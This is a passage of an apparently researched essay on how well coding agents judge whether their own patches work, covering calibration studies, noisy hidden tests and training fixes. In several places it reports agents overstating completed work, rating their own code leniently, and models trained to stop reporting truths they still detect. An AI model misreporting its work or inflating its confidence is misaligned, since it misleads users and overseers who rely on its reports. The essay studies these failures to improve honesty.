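Confidence in success fell during the work on 71% of GPT's tasks and 97% of Claude's, but it fell about as much on tasks the models solved as on tasks they failed. An agent that stopped whenever its confidence dropped would therefore have abandoned good attempts as well as bad ones.

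Searching for bugs brought the average estimates closer to the pass rates. In one task from Open Library, an online book catalogue, the patch added a book identifier to the list of fields that a search fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of passing. The agent that searched for bugs noticed that another function drops the identifier before returning the results, and it gave the patch 25%. The patch failed. For GPT, however, the bug search lowered estimates for passing and failing patches by almost the same amount, 11 and 12 points. Rescaling the estimates could have done that without the search. For Gemini and Claude, estimates fell further on failing patches than on passing ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. The bug search also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52.

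### Are newer models better?

These three models date from late 2025, and nobody seems to have published the same test on newer ones. The average gap has probably shrunk since then because models now pass more tasks, whether or not they judge their own code any better. OpenAI reports that frontier models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model that passes 80% of tasks and still gives an average estimate of 77% is no longer overconfident on average, even if it can't tell its good patches from its bad ones. AUROC is therefore more informative than the average gap for current models.

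In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut found that newer and larger models generally weren't better at discriminating between success and failure, although Claude models did trend that way. Most of the models they tested did better than chance, and all were overconfident. On tasks with many steps, several became more overconfident as they progressed, the opposite of what Kaddour and colleagues saw. Some models became less overconfident after seeing examples of their own failures in the prompt, but others didn't.

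Later work suggests that agents still overstate what they have completed. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, describes builders that claim to have completed work when their own records contradict the claim. This evidence is qualitative and doesn't include probabilities.

### How much of the gap could wrong labels explain?

Kaddour and colleagues compared the models' estimates with test results, so unfair tests could account for part of the gap. OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken gives a rough upper limit on that part. If 30 of the 100 tasks were broken and the tests rejected a correct patch on every one of them, each model's true success rate would be 30 points above its pass rate. The table also shows the limit using the human reviewers' higher count of 34.1%.

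| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Pass rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Highest true success rate, 30% broken | 65% | 52% | 57% |
| Highest true success rate, 34.1% broken | 69% | 56% | 61% |
| Failing patches that must be correct to close the gap | 38 of 65 | 55 of 78 | 34 of 73 |

If 30% of tasks are broken, GPT remains overconfident by 8 points, Gemini by 25 and Claude by 4. If 34.1% are broken, Claude's gap closes, GPT's shrinks to 4 points and Gemini's to 21. These figures are only simple arithmetic on two separate studies. A random sample of 100 tasks could easily contain anywhere from 22 to 38 broken ones. With 38 broken, GPT's gap would close as well, but Gemini's would still be 17 points.

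The true effect is probably much smaller, because the calculation makes every assumption in the models' favour. OpenAI's broken tasks include some whose main fault is that the tests are too lenient. Without those, about 23% to 25% of the benchmark remains, and the limits fall to roughly 60%, 47% and 52%. A patch can also be wrong even when the test that rejects it is unfair. If 30% of the patches that failed on 25 unfair tasks were correct, the share that passed when Zhang and colleagues regraded 20 SWE-Gym tasks, the true success rates would be about 8 points above the pass rates. (The share could be higher, since these models are stronger than the one Zhang and colleagues used.)

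Lenient tests have the opposite effect and understate overconfidence. If 29.2% of the passing patches were wrong, as in Yao and colleagues' audit of SWE-bench Pro, and no correct patch had failed, the true success rates would be about 25%, 16% and 19%. The overconfidence would be 6 to 10 points larger than measured.

Wrong labels can also make a model's discrimination look worse than it is. If 30 of GPT's 65 failing patches were correct, many comparisons between a "success" and a "failure" would compare two correct patches. If the labelling errors were unrelated to the model's estimates, the true distance of AUROC from 0.5 would be the measured distance divided by 35/65, the share of failing patches that are actually incorrect. GPT's AUROC would rise from 0.58 to about 0.65. The same calculation raises Claude's from 0.55 to 0.58 and Gemini's from 0.51 to 0.52. So even if the tests were very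 unfair, none of these models would be good at telling its correct patches from its incorrect ones.

### Do models go easy on their own work?

The agents in this experiment reviewed each patch in a new conversation. Coding agents usually report on their work in the same conversation in which they wrote the code, and this seems to make them more lenient. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had models write patches for SWE-bench issues and rate their correctness. When a user message presented the patch in a new conversation, the ratings almost perfectly separated patches that passed SWE-bench's official tests from those that failed (AUROC 0.99). The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the model rated a patch from its own previous turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in one response. In these two cases, ratings rose mainly for wrong patches.

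An AUROC of 0.99 is far above any score in the SWE-bench Pro experiment, possibly because the failing patches had more obvious faults or the models remembered some of the fixes. The drop within the same experiment is therefore better evidence than the scores themselves.

The bias was strongest when a model rated code it had written itself, and it often disappeared when the code came from another model. Telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. For insecure patches, for instance, ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale, whatever the model was told about who wrote them. A developer who tests a reviewing model on a fixed set of other models' patches could therefore miss the bias. Longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce it.

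Kaddour and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The models judged patches in new conversations and showed no general preference for their own work. On 25 tasks, GPT's estimates averaged 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's averaged 91% for GPT's patches and 72% for its own. The study's figures may therefore understate the overconfidence of an agent that gives its estimate at the end of its own session, which is when the training described in the first section asks for it.

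Besides leniency, another obstacle is that the mistakes that get past tests can be hard to see. Zhang had two newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, solve MBPP problems and then review their own passing programs without running them. The models had to tell which of these programs also passed the extra tests. AUROC was 0.62 for DeepSeek and 0.64 for MiMo. On passing but wrong programs from the small Qwen model, the same reviewers had scored 0.89 and 0.79.

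Zhang had each reviewer assess the other's programs as well as its own, to test whether reviewers favoured their own code. All four combinations of author and reviewer scored between 0.59 and 0.64. The stronger models' mistakes were apparently harder to recognise regardless of the reviewer, although the experiment was too imprecise to rule out that reviewers were modestly worse at judging their own code. Explicit statements about who had written the code also produced no sign of favouritism.

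Even the score of 0.62 may overstate how well a model can tell which of its programs are wrong. For about 85% of DeepSeek's false positives and 78% of MiMo's, there was no correct program by the same model for the same problem to compare with, so the scores may come largely from recognising problems with weak tests. However, the extra tests also mislabel some correct programs as wrong, which would lower the measured score. The results cover only two models and short problems, and Zhang presents them as exploratory.

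This affects how often the penalty for honest bug reports matters. The pandas example assumed that the model suspected its patch was wrong. A model with an AUROC near 0.6 will seldom have a well-founded suspicion, so much of its false confidence would be honest error. Better labels could correct that error only if the model learned to recognise the faults.

### What training on outcomes achieves

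Code models have long been poorly calibrated. *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code* (Spiess, Gros and colleagues, 2024) found that only 52% of line completions with an average token probability above 90% passed their tests. Training can improve calibration, but no published experiment seems to have rewarded a coding agent for how well its own stated probability matched hidden test results. The closest work uses other tasks, uses other labels, or has a separate model make the prediction.

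Damani and colleagues used the most similar method. They trained two versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with the RLCR reward, one on 20,000 HotpotQA questions about encyclopedia text and the other on 15,000 mathematics problems. The correctness labels came from answer keys. The table compares RLCR with training on correctness alone.

| Training and test questions | Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
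|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Mathematics | Correctness | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Trained on HotpotQA, tested on six other collections | Correctness | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Trained on HotpotQA, tested on six other collections | RLCR | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The reward improved both calibration and discrimination with almost no loss of accuracy. The improvement carried over to unfamiliar questions, though an error of 0.21 is still large. Reasoning about uncertainty wasn't enough by itself. When the researchers asked the model trained on correctness to analyse its uncertainty between answering and stating its confidence, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

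A model's calibration error can fall even when the model gets no better at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones, as happened with the model trained on correctness. Before training, it answered 39.7% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.53 and an AUROC of 0.54. Training cut the calibration error to 0.37 because the model answered more questions correctly, but its AUROC fell to 0.50, which is chance level.

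These results may not transfer fully to code. Damani and colleagues removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the HotpotQA questions, so a model could often see that it lacked the information to answer. A coding agent rarely gets such a clear signal that a patch is wrong. The labels Damani and colleagues used were also much cleaner than the results of typical hidden tests.

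### A critic that predicts test results

In *ExecuCritic*, Cao and He (2026) use code and hidden tests, but a separate critic predicts whether the code works. They add two small sets of trainable weights to one frozen model, one set for writing code and the other for judging it. The critic reads a task and a program, writes a short critique and then gives a verdict. Its estimate is the probability it assigns to "pass". It learns directly from the test results of programs the coder writes during training, and is not rewarded for stating a numerical estimate.

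The tests came from CodeContests and APPS (two collections of programming-contest problems), SWE-Gym, and a set of repository edits. The critic therefore learned partly from SWE-Gym's tests, which are often unfair.

The trained critic had a calibration error of 0.061 and an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.213 and 0.60 for a critic that was only prompted. The evaluation combined programs from four benchmarks of very different difficulty. The trained coder solves 84% of the problems in HumanEval+, a set of short functions, but only 18% of SWE-bench Lite. If the four benchmarks contributed equally and the programs passed at the coder's reported rates, a critic that recognised only which benchmark each program came from could reach an AUROC of about 0.76. The trained critic's AUROC is therefore weak evidence that it can judge individual programs.

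A ranking test gives better evidence. The critic ranked candidate SWE-bench Verified patches before anyone ran them and scored 66.9 for placing good patches near the top, compared with 48.8 for the prompted reviewer. It also reduced test runs per solved task from 18.6 to 10.7. All these results measure how well the critic predicts test outcomes, and Cao and He didn't check its verdicts against an independent judgement of the code.

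### Forecasting the next check

In *ANTE*, Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026) train an agent to forecast the result of each command before running it. Before running a test, for example, the agent predicts whether it will pass, then decides whether to trust the prediction or abstain. A trusted prediction earns a reward if it is right and a penalty if it is wrong. The penalty depends on the accuracy the developers want. If they want 80%, the penalty is four times the reward, so trusting a prediction raises the agent's score on average only when the prediction has more than an 80% chance of being right. Abstaining carries a small fixed penalty.

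The labels for these forecasts come from checks that the agent runs itself, such as an existing test or a script that reproduces the bug. Hidden tests affect only the reward for solving the task. The agent's checks provide many labels for exactly the outcomes it predicted, but they don't establish that the code works. An agent can correctly predict that its script will pass and still submit a patch that breaks something the script doesn't cover.

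During training, forecast accuracy rose from 44% to 69%. Part of that rise may have come from the agent getting better at coding, since "pass" is a safer forecast when more checks pass. The trained agent solved 57.2% of SWE-bench Verified, 6.2 percentage points more than one trained without the forecasts. Ge and colleagues' results show a gain in coding skill, but they don't show whether the agent would better predict whether its finished patch works.

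### Rewarding reports of bugs

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) examine rewards for admitting that code is wrong. They showed two models of about 3 to 4 billion parameters short MBPP programs, half of them correct and half with a planted bug. A model could answer "correct", or answer "buggy" and give an input that exposes the bug. The training program checked each "buggy" answer by running its input through a reference solution. It rewarded every "correct" answer without checking, so each buggy program stood in for one whose bug the tests miss.

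A model that calls a buggy program "correct" always gets the reward for that answer, but one that calls it "buggy" is rewarded only if the input it provides exposes the bug. Before this training, one model's inputs exposed the bug 73.5% of the time. Reporting the bug therefore earns a higher reward on average only if the reward for a confirmed bug is more than 1.36 times the reward for "correct" (1 ÷ 0.735).

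This rule predicted the outcomes well. In every run where reporting bugs earned more reward on average, the model was still reporting them at the end of training. In some runs just above the threshold, bug reports first fell almost to zero and then recovered. A developer who stopped such a run early could wrongly conclude that the reward had failed.

Rewarding bug reports much more heavily caused a different problem. When reporting a bug earned three times as much reward on average as saying "correct", the models recognised only 45% and 52% of the correct programs as correct. When it earned twice as much, they recognised about as many as before training. The reward for bug reports therefore has to fall within a fairly narrow range, which shifts as the model gets better at finding bugs.

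The experiment used other people's programs with planted bugs, so it doesn't show whether a model would report faults in its own work. Bottman and Oblomkov also trained models on logic puzzles with a similar reward. In some runs the models stopped giving the honest answer, but a simple classifier could still recover the truth from their internal activity. Training apparently changed what the models reported more than what they could detect.

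## Can honest success estimates be learned from unreliable labels?

If training mostly changes what a model reports, a developer with imperfect tests might still get honest estimates by changing the reward. How well this works depends on what the developer knows about the tests' errors. The simplest method needs only the tests' false-positive rate *a* and false-negative rate *b*, and assumes both are the same for every patch.

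### Correcting the label when the error rates are known

Let *T* be the test result, 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training program replaces it with

corrected label = (*T* − *a*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

With the running example's rates (*a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1), a pass becomes 1.14 and a fail becomes −0.29. Correct code passes 90% of the time, so its corrected label averages 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29, which is 1 apart from rounding. Wrong code passes 20% of the time, so its corrected label averages 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29, which is 0 apart from rounding. The average corrected label therefore equals the true correctness of the code, although no single corrected label is accurate.

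The RLCR reward of Damani and colleagues requires only that labels be correct on average. Because the label *c* is always 0 or 1, their formula *c* − (*q* − *c*)² simplifies to 2*qc* − *q*². This is linear in *c*, so a label with the right average gives the right average reward. For example, a patch with a 5% chance of working passes 23.5% of the time. Its corrected label averages (0.235 − 0.2) / 0.7, or 0.05, so the model now earns the highest average reward by stating 5% instead of 23.5%.

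The general method comes from *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), by Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues. They proved that such a correction works for any bounded penalty if *a* and *b* sum to less than 1. On one synthetic dataset, their classifiers stayed above 88% accuracy with 40% of the labels corrupted. Natarajan and colleagues measured the accuracy of yes-or-no predictions, not the quality of probabilities. *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016) applied corrections of this kind to deep networks.

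It matters that the score is bounded, because the correction can turn a penalty into a reward. After a pass, the corrected penalty is 1.14 times the penalty for a pass minus 0.14 times the penalty for a fail. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out that a corrected penalty can be negative even if the original never is. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for stating 100% before a fail has no limit, so subtracting part of it gives the model an unlimited bonus for stating 100% whenever the tests pass. With the Brier score, the reward after a pass is never more than 1.29.

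Corrected labels also vary more than true ones. For the patch with a 5% chance of working, their variance is about eight times as large, so the model needs about eight times as many attempts to learn the estimate equally precisely. With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.4, a pass gets a corrected label of 5 and a fail gets −5. For a patch with an even chance of working, the variance is about 100 times that of the true label. If the two rates add up to 1, the tests carry no information about the code and the formula divides by zero.

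### What the correction has achieved so far

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) applied the correction to language models in *Noise-corrected GRPO* and found that standard GRPO cancels it when the label is the whole reward. Subtracting the group average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same scores for labels of 1.14 and −0.29 as for labels of 1 and 0. They therefore used Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, or divided by an estimate of the standard deviation with true labels. A self-assessment reward also depends separately on the stated probability, so GRPO doesn't cancel the correction completely. But dividing by the standard deviation still distorts the average, so Dr. GRPO is safer there too.

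In one experiment on grade-school mathematics, El Mansouri and colleagues randomly marked 20% of wrong answers correct and 30% of correct answers wrong. A small Qwen model solved 65.9% of the problems when trained without the correction, 70.6% with it and 74.3% when trained on true labels. They also tried the method on the APPS programming problems, using a language model as a grader, which accepted 53% of wrong programs and rejected 23% of correct ones. The correction raised one model's accuracy from 9.01% to 10.50% and another's from 8.55% to 8.68%. The grader read the programs instead of running them, so the experiment doesn't show how well the correction handles the errors of test suites.

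In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed a variant that needs only *b*. To estimate *b*, a small language model rechecks rejected answers during training. Rechecking about 10% of rejections is enough, according to Gupta and Joshi. The variant worked well in mathematics, but it wouldn't be enough for self-assessment, because *a* also shifts the best probability to state.

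All of these experiments measured how well models solve problems. No published study appears to have corrected the labels for a self-assessment reward.

### When every task has its own error rates

Hidden tests rarely have the same error rates on every task. The table shows the effect of correcting every label with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1 when some tasks have different rates.

| Tests | Chance that the code works | Chance of passing | Best estimate after the correction |
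|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 5% | 23.5% | 5% |
| Thin (*a* = 0.8, *b* = 0) | 10% | 82% | 89% |
| Overly strict (*a* = 0, *b* = 0.9) | 95% | 9.5% | 0% |
| Perfect | 10% | 10% | 0% |

On the thinly tested task, the correction makes the estimate worse, because (0.82 − 0.2) / 0.7 is 0.89. On the overly strict task, the corrected label averages below zero, so the closest probability the model can state is 0%.

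Using the true average false-positive rate doesn't solve the problem. Suppose again that half the tasks have thin tests, half have perfect tests and every patch has a 10% chance of working. The average false-positive rate is 40%. If the model can't distinguish the two kinds of task, its patches pass 46% of the time and it learns to estimate (0.46 − 0.4) / 0.6, which is the correct 10%. If it can distinguish them, it learns to estimate 70% on tasks with thin tests and 0% on the others. The averaged correction is accurate only while the model can't predict which tests are weak, and the reward still encourages it to learn to predict this.

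Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the variant by Cai and colleagues on errors that depend on the question. In mathematics, they replaced half the answers in the key with a model's wrong answers. Although they gave the algorithm the true error rates, it did no better overall than plain GRPO. They also trained models to translate questions into database queries, which is closer to coding. Of the 600 training examples, 372 had errors, which the researchers corrected by hand. Models trained with the algorithm on the original examples scored 5.1% to 16.3% below models trained on the corrected ones, and for one model the algorithm did worse than plain GRPO.

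In the query data, if the reference query gives the wrong result, every correct query fails, so *b* is 1 for that question. Using an average rate cannot turn those failures into useful labels.

### Estimating the error rates

A developer usually has to estimate the tests' error rates, because pass rates alone don't reveal them. If 48% of patches pass, 40% may be correct, as in the first section's invented table. But the correct share could also be 48%, if the tests make no errors, or 13%, if they pass 40% of wrong patches and never fail a correct one. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes the need to know the error rates as a bottleneck and proposes a way to train yes-or-no classifiers without them. But the problem can't be avoided in general, as a later paper's title states: *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023).

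*Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (2014) describes a shortcut that estimates *a* as the lowest predicted chance of a positive label, on the reasoning that even an obviously negative case gets a positive label at that rate. With hidden tests, the estimate would be zero, because an empty patch always fails the fail-to-pass tests. Yet the same tests may pass many wrong patches from agents that made a real attempt.

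The alternative is to have reviewers check a sample of patches. If 20 of 100 wrong patches passed the tests, the estimate of *a* is 20%, with a margin of about 8 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 100)). A margin of 4 points takes about 400 wrong patches, and a margin of 2 points takes about 1,500. The reviewers must check more patches than that, because they don't know in advance which are wrong. To find 100 wrong patches, they would have to check about 170 in the invented table, or about 500 if the model gets 80% of its patches right.

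An 8-point error in *a* matters most for patches that are unlikely to work. When the true *a* is 20%, a patch with a 5% chance of working gets a best estimate of 15% if the developer uses 12% for *a*, and 0% if the developer uses 28%. For a patch with a 95% chance of working, the best estimate stays between 94% and 96%.

El Mansouri and colleagues derive a sample size that is large enough whatever the error rates are. To get 1 − *a* − *b* within 10% of its true value with 95% confidence, a developer with the running example's tests would need about 1,800 correct and 1,800 wrong solutions. The usual approximation gives about 200 of each. Both figures assume independent errors. If a weak test passes every wrong patch for its task, ten of them provide little more information than one, so the sample should cover many tasks.

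Error rates can also depend on the kind of wrong patch. El Mansouri and colleagues made their wrong solutions by altering numbers in correct mathematical answers and adding bugs to correct programs, which requires no reviewers. But a test suite may catch planted bugs more or less often than the model's own mistakes. Error rates can also change as the model improves, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring them on the model's own output at the start and end of training.

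A developer could try to estimate the rates for each task. On the thinly tested task, the right formula turns a pass into 1 and a fail into −4, and these values average to the correct 10%. But even with 100 wrong patches from that task, the margin of error on *a* is 8 points, so the best estimate could be anywhere from 0% to 36%. Collecting 100 wrong patches for each of 512 tasks would take over 50,000 reviews.

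El Mansouri and colleagues used the same false-positive and false-negative rates for all problems and suggest estimating separate rates for groups of problems, such as levels of difficulty. In SWE-Gym, this would help more with false negatives, which are concentrated on hard tasks, than with false positives, which are common at every level.

### Checking random attempts during training

A developer who can have some attempts reviewed during training doesn't need to know the error rates. Suppose reviewers check one attempt in ten, chosen at random. The program uses the test result as the label for every attempt, but if an attempt was checked, it adds ten times the reviewers' verdict minus the test result. A wrong patch that passes then gets a label of 1 nine times out of ten and a label of 1 + 10 × (0 − 1), or −9, the tenth time, so its average label is 0, which is correct. The average is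 correct however the errors are spread across tasks, as long as the reviewers are right.

Eight attempts at each of 512 tasks make 4,096 attempts. About 410 of them would need a review, which at half an hour each takes about 205 hours for one pass through the tasks. The occasional label of −9 also makes training less stable. Checking suspicious tasks more often would reduce both problems, provided the program multiplies the difference by a smaller number for those tasks (two, if reviewers check every second attempt). Developers could replace the reviewers with stronger tests, but the estimates would then be only as reliable as those tests. Nobody seems to have tried the method on self-assessment of code.

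### Recalibrating the finished model

Converting the model's estimates after training takes less work than changing the training. Reviewers check a random sample of the finished model's patches, and the developer fits a curve that maps the model's estimates to the share of patches that work. If the model's estimate is 82% and only 60% of such patches work, the user sees 60%. The developer doesn't need to know *a* or *b*, and can fit a two-parameter curve with about a hundred checked patches.

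*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tested this on code, although its model judged other models' solutions. The model reads a solution without running it and estimates the probability that it is correct. On short Python programs, its calibration error was 0.162 before any adjustment. A calibration curve fitted to mathematics answers reduced the error only to 0.142, whereas refitting the curve on 100 labelled programs reduced it to 0.090. The checked sample should therefore resemble the work users will give the model. Difficulty also matters. On hard mathematics problems, the model's estimates averaged 28% after the mathematics calibration, but only 17% of the answers were correct.

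Before recalibration, the judge gave 487 of the 1,024 programs a probability above 90%, and 74% of those 487 were correct. A recalibration curve can lower their estimates to about 74%, but it can't identify which ones are wrong.

Differences between test suites cause the same problem. Suppose a model's estimated chance of success is 82% for two equally common kinds of patch. Those on thinly tested tasks work 10% of the time, and those on thoroughly tested tasks work 82% of the time. Recalibration changes both estimates to 46%, which is right on average but off by 36 percentage points for each kind.

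Developers who recalibrate on hidden test results instead of checked patches will fit the calibration curve to the wrong target. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (Penso, 2025) found that calibration methods are more sensitive to wrong labels than training is. Penso corrects the measured accuracy for known label error rates before fitting the curve. This requires only the average error rate among predictions with similar confidence, not the rate for each case. Penso tested the method on image classifiers, including medical ones, but not on code.

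### Withholding the reward on doubtful tasks

If an audit suggests that a task's tests are unreliable, the program can leave out the self-assessment reward on that task and still reward the patch. The 57 never-solved SWE-Gym tasks with unfair tests are good candidates for this.

The decision to withhold the reward should depend on the task, not on the test result. Suppose a developer distrusts failures and withholds the reward from half of the 52 failing patches in the invented table. The model is then trained on 48 passes and 26 failures, and learns to state a 65% chance of success, although 48% of its patches pass and only 40% work.

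Giving doubtful tasks a small weight is a less reliable solution. In the example with half thin and half perfect tests, suppose the self-assessment reward on the thinly tested tasks counts for a tenth as much. A model that can't tell the tasks apart learns to estimate 17%, much closer to the true 10% than the earlier 46%. But a model that recognises thin tests still does best by estimating 82% on those tasks, because the weight shrinks the reward without changing which estimate earns the most. Standard GRPO can also cancel the weight in groups where every attempt passes, because it divides the rewards by their standard deviation. Applying the weight after that step or using Dr. GRPO avoids this.

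A developer who withholds the reward on many hard tasks should keep it on those whose tests have passed an audit, so the model still practices predicting failure. Gupta and Joshi report evidence on both choices from experiments in which models learned from their own majority answers. When a checking tool was right about only 25% to 39% of the answers it accepted, using its verdicts as weights helped, but using them to discard answers did harm. In another experiment, true labels for 20% of the problems prevented training from collapsing when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. Neither experiment rewarded self-assessment or used hidden tests, so they are only weak guides to what would work here.

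### Asking two separate questions

A developer can also ask the model for separate estimates of the probability that the hidden tests will pass and the probability that the code does what the user asked. The test result is the right label for the first estimate, however bad the tests are. The developer should score the second only against reviewers' verdicts or other labels they trust.

Asking the model for separate estimates of whether its code will pass the tests and whether the code works would remove the penalty for honest bug reports, as long as the test result affected only the reward for the first estimate. In the pandas example, the model could state a 98% chance of passing and a 2% chance that the code works, and it would still earn almost the full reward for its test forecast. On the pylint task, it could state 5% for the tests and 95% for the code.

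The program has to apply each reward only to the tokens of the statement being scored, as in the earlier experiment that limited a calibration reward to the confidence part of the output. Otherwise, the reward for a good test forecast would also reinforce whatever the model wrote about the code.

The harder problem is that trusted labels are scarce. With few of them, the model may learn to give the same estimate for whether code will pass its tests and whether it is correct, which would be right for most tasks. An evaluator could check for this with patches that pass their tests but are known to be wrong. If the model has learned the difference, its estimate of correctness should be clearly lower for these patches than for correct ones with the same chance of passing.

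Agnihotri and Kapoor offer some evidence that one model can answer different questions about the same solution. Their judge model gave the probability that a mathematical answer was correct and, when asked a different question, identified the first wrong step. It found that step more accurately than a model trained specifically to do this. But it judged other models' mathematics, and nobody appears to have trained a coding model to make separate statements about its tests and its code.

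Some patches, like the undecided cases in Wang and colleagues' audit, will have no label for the second statement even after a review. The program can still reward the test forecast for these patches and leave the second statement unscored.

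## Can a confident model help find faulty tests?

One SWE-bench Pro task is to replace an old tracing setting in Flipt with a new one. Every correct patch also updates a sample configuration file. The hidden tests include their own changes to that file, and the original grading program couldn't apply them to the updated copy, so it failed the patch. Dan and colleagues found that such clashes had caused 44 failed runs. If a model had been sure of a correct patch that failed this way, its confidence would have been a clue that the grading was at fault.

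Researchers already use this kind of clue to clean labelled datasets. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt and Jiang, 2019) uses a model's predictions to estimate how often examples of each true category carry each wrong label. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) applied this method to ten well-known datasets of images, text and sound. The researchers flagged the examples whose labels conflicted most with the predictions, then had five people check each one (or a sample, for the two largest datasets). On average, 51% of the flagged labels were wrong, ranging from 15% for handwritten digits to 90% for sound recordings.

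An auditor would inspect the tests when a model is sure its patch works but the tests fail it, or sure its patch is broken but the tests pass it.

### What is a confident failure worth?

Suppose 200 of 1,000 failed attempts contain correct code. An auditor who inspects failures at random finds a wrong label 20% of the time. Suppose also that the model is confident in 80% of the correct patches and 62% of the wrong ones. The second figure comes from Kaddour and colleagues, who found that 62% of the estimates for failing patches were 70% or higher. (Some of those patches may have been correct, so the share for wrong code could be slightly lower.) An auditor who inspects only the failures where the model was confident checks 160 correct patches and 496 wrong ones. Only 24% of these 656 inspections reveal a test error, so finding one takes about four inspections instead of five.

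The table shows how the result improves when the model is confident in fewer wrong patches. The same 160 errors are found in every row. The AUROC values are calculated on the assumption that the model has only two levels of confidence.

| Wrong patches the model is confident in | Flags | Flags that are real test errors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 656 | 24% | 0.59 |
| 30% | 400 | 40% | 0.75 |
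| 10% | 240 | 67% | 0.85 |
| 5% | 200 | 80% | 0.88 |

The models that reviewed finished SWE-bench Pro patches had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58, so the top row shows roughly the best results an auditor could expect from them. Recalibrating their estimates wouldn't help, because it leaves the patches in the same order.

Requiring models to agree helps if they make different mistakes. If a second model has the same rates as the first and its errors are independent, both are confident in 128 correct patches and about 307 wrong ones, so 29% of the patches they flag are correct. Adding a third such model raises that share to 35%, but only 102 of the 200 correct patches are then flagged.

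Real models often make the same mistakes. When Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to predict the outcome of each task before the work began, all three agreed on 87% of the tasks, but 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When the models reviewed finished patches and had to look for bugs first, they agreed on 44% of the tasks and were right in 38% of those cases. An auditor should therefore give little weight to agreement between models that are all overconfident.

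Confidence is even less helpful for finding wrong code that passes. In the same study, only 11% of the estimates for passing patches were below 30%, so a model with similar confidence would flag few of these patches as broken.

### Evidence from the attempts themselves

A model's record of passes and failures can be a better guide to faulty tests than its confidence. Of the SWE-Gym tasks that the small model never solved, 74% had an unfair test, compared with 28% of the whole sample of 512. An auditor could therefore look for unfair tests among the never-solved tasks without asking the model for any estimates, but would miss the 85 unfair tasks that the model sometimes solved, which caused most of the harm in training. The model's confidence might help find those, though nobody appears to have tested this.

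Reading the failed patches also helps find faulty tests. OpenAI's filter for SWE-bench Pro drew on models' attempts. The agent-assisted review confirmed 70% of the tasks the filter flagged, and the engineers confirmed 87%. For SWE-bench Pro V2, Dan and colleagues ran four agent setups on every task and had a model decide whether the agent or the task caused each failure. The model flagged a task if the tests had rejected a patch that fitted a reasonable reading of the instruction. It flagged 54 tasks, including 39 missed by an earlier audit that had compared the instructions with the tests and the gold patch without running any code.

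Submitted patches are equally useful for finding weak tests. Yao and colleagues first had an agent write extra tests from the task description, the existing tests and the gold patch. On three benchmarks, these tests caught 13% of the wrong patches that the full audit found. When the agent also studied a few randomly chosen submissions per task and reused the resulting tests on the others, the share rose to 72%, at 15% of the full audit's cost. However, as described earlier, the full audit supported only about half of this cheaper method's rejections.

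### How the SWE-Gym audit turns suspicion into proof

Zhang and colleagues didn't count a suspected error until they had reproduced it by running code. They used two model families, one built on Claude Opus 5.5 and the other on GPT-6.1 Sol. After removing tasks with broken environments or flaky tests, they looked for tests that reject correct fixes as follows:

1. Both families rate every assertion (a single check within a test) in the fail-to-pass tests. They see the issue, the tests, the gold patch and related code, but not how often models solve the task.
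2. If neither family sees a problem, the task is cleared.
3. If either family suspects an assertion, each writes an alternative fix that follows the issue but differs from the gold patch in the disputed detail. It then runs the tests on that fix.
4. If the families disagree or are unsure, each reviews the other's fix and they debate the case once.

The audit records an error only if the tests reject an alternative that at least one family considers reasonable. The audit's last step cleared 171 of the 374 tasks that reached it. In the pandas task whose test requires the developers' exact warning, both families worded the warning differently and failed. Across tasks, the alternatives were otherwise sound, with 98% passing every pass-to-pass test and 92% also passing every fail-to-pass test that contained no disputed assertion.

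The audit counts a passing patch as wrong only if both model families label it incorrect and a counterexample script confirms the error. The families label each patch without seeing the gold patch or the tests. Of 1,854 passing patches, the Claude family labeled 705 incorrect and the GPT family 1,088. Both labeled 656 incorrect, and running the scripts confirmed 484 of those. The other 172 may also be wrong, because this rule catches only patches that break something that used to work.

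Two of the researchers then labelled 105 items blind and without AI help. Both judged 33 of the 45 disputed assertions unfair. Among 30 assertions that the audit had not disputed, one researcher found three unfair and the other one. Of 15 patches that the audit called false positives, one researcher judged 10 incorrect and the other 12, so a fifth to a third of the audit's false-positive verdicts may be mistaken, although the sample is small. Running a script proves that two patches behave differently, but someone still has to judge whether the difference matters.

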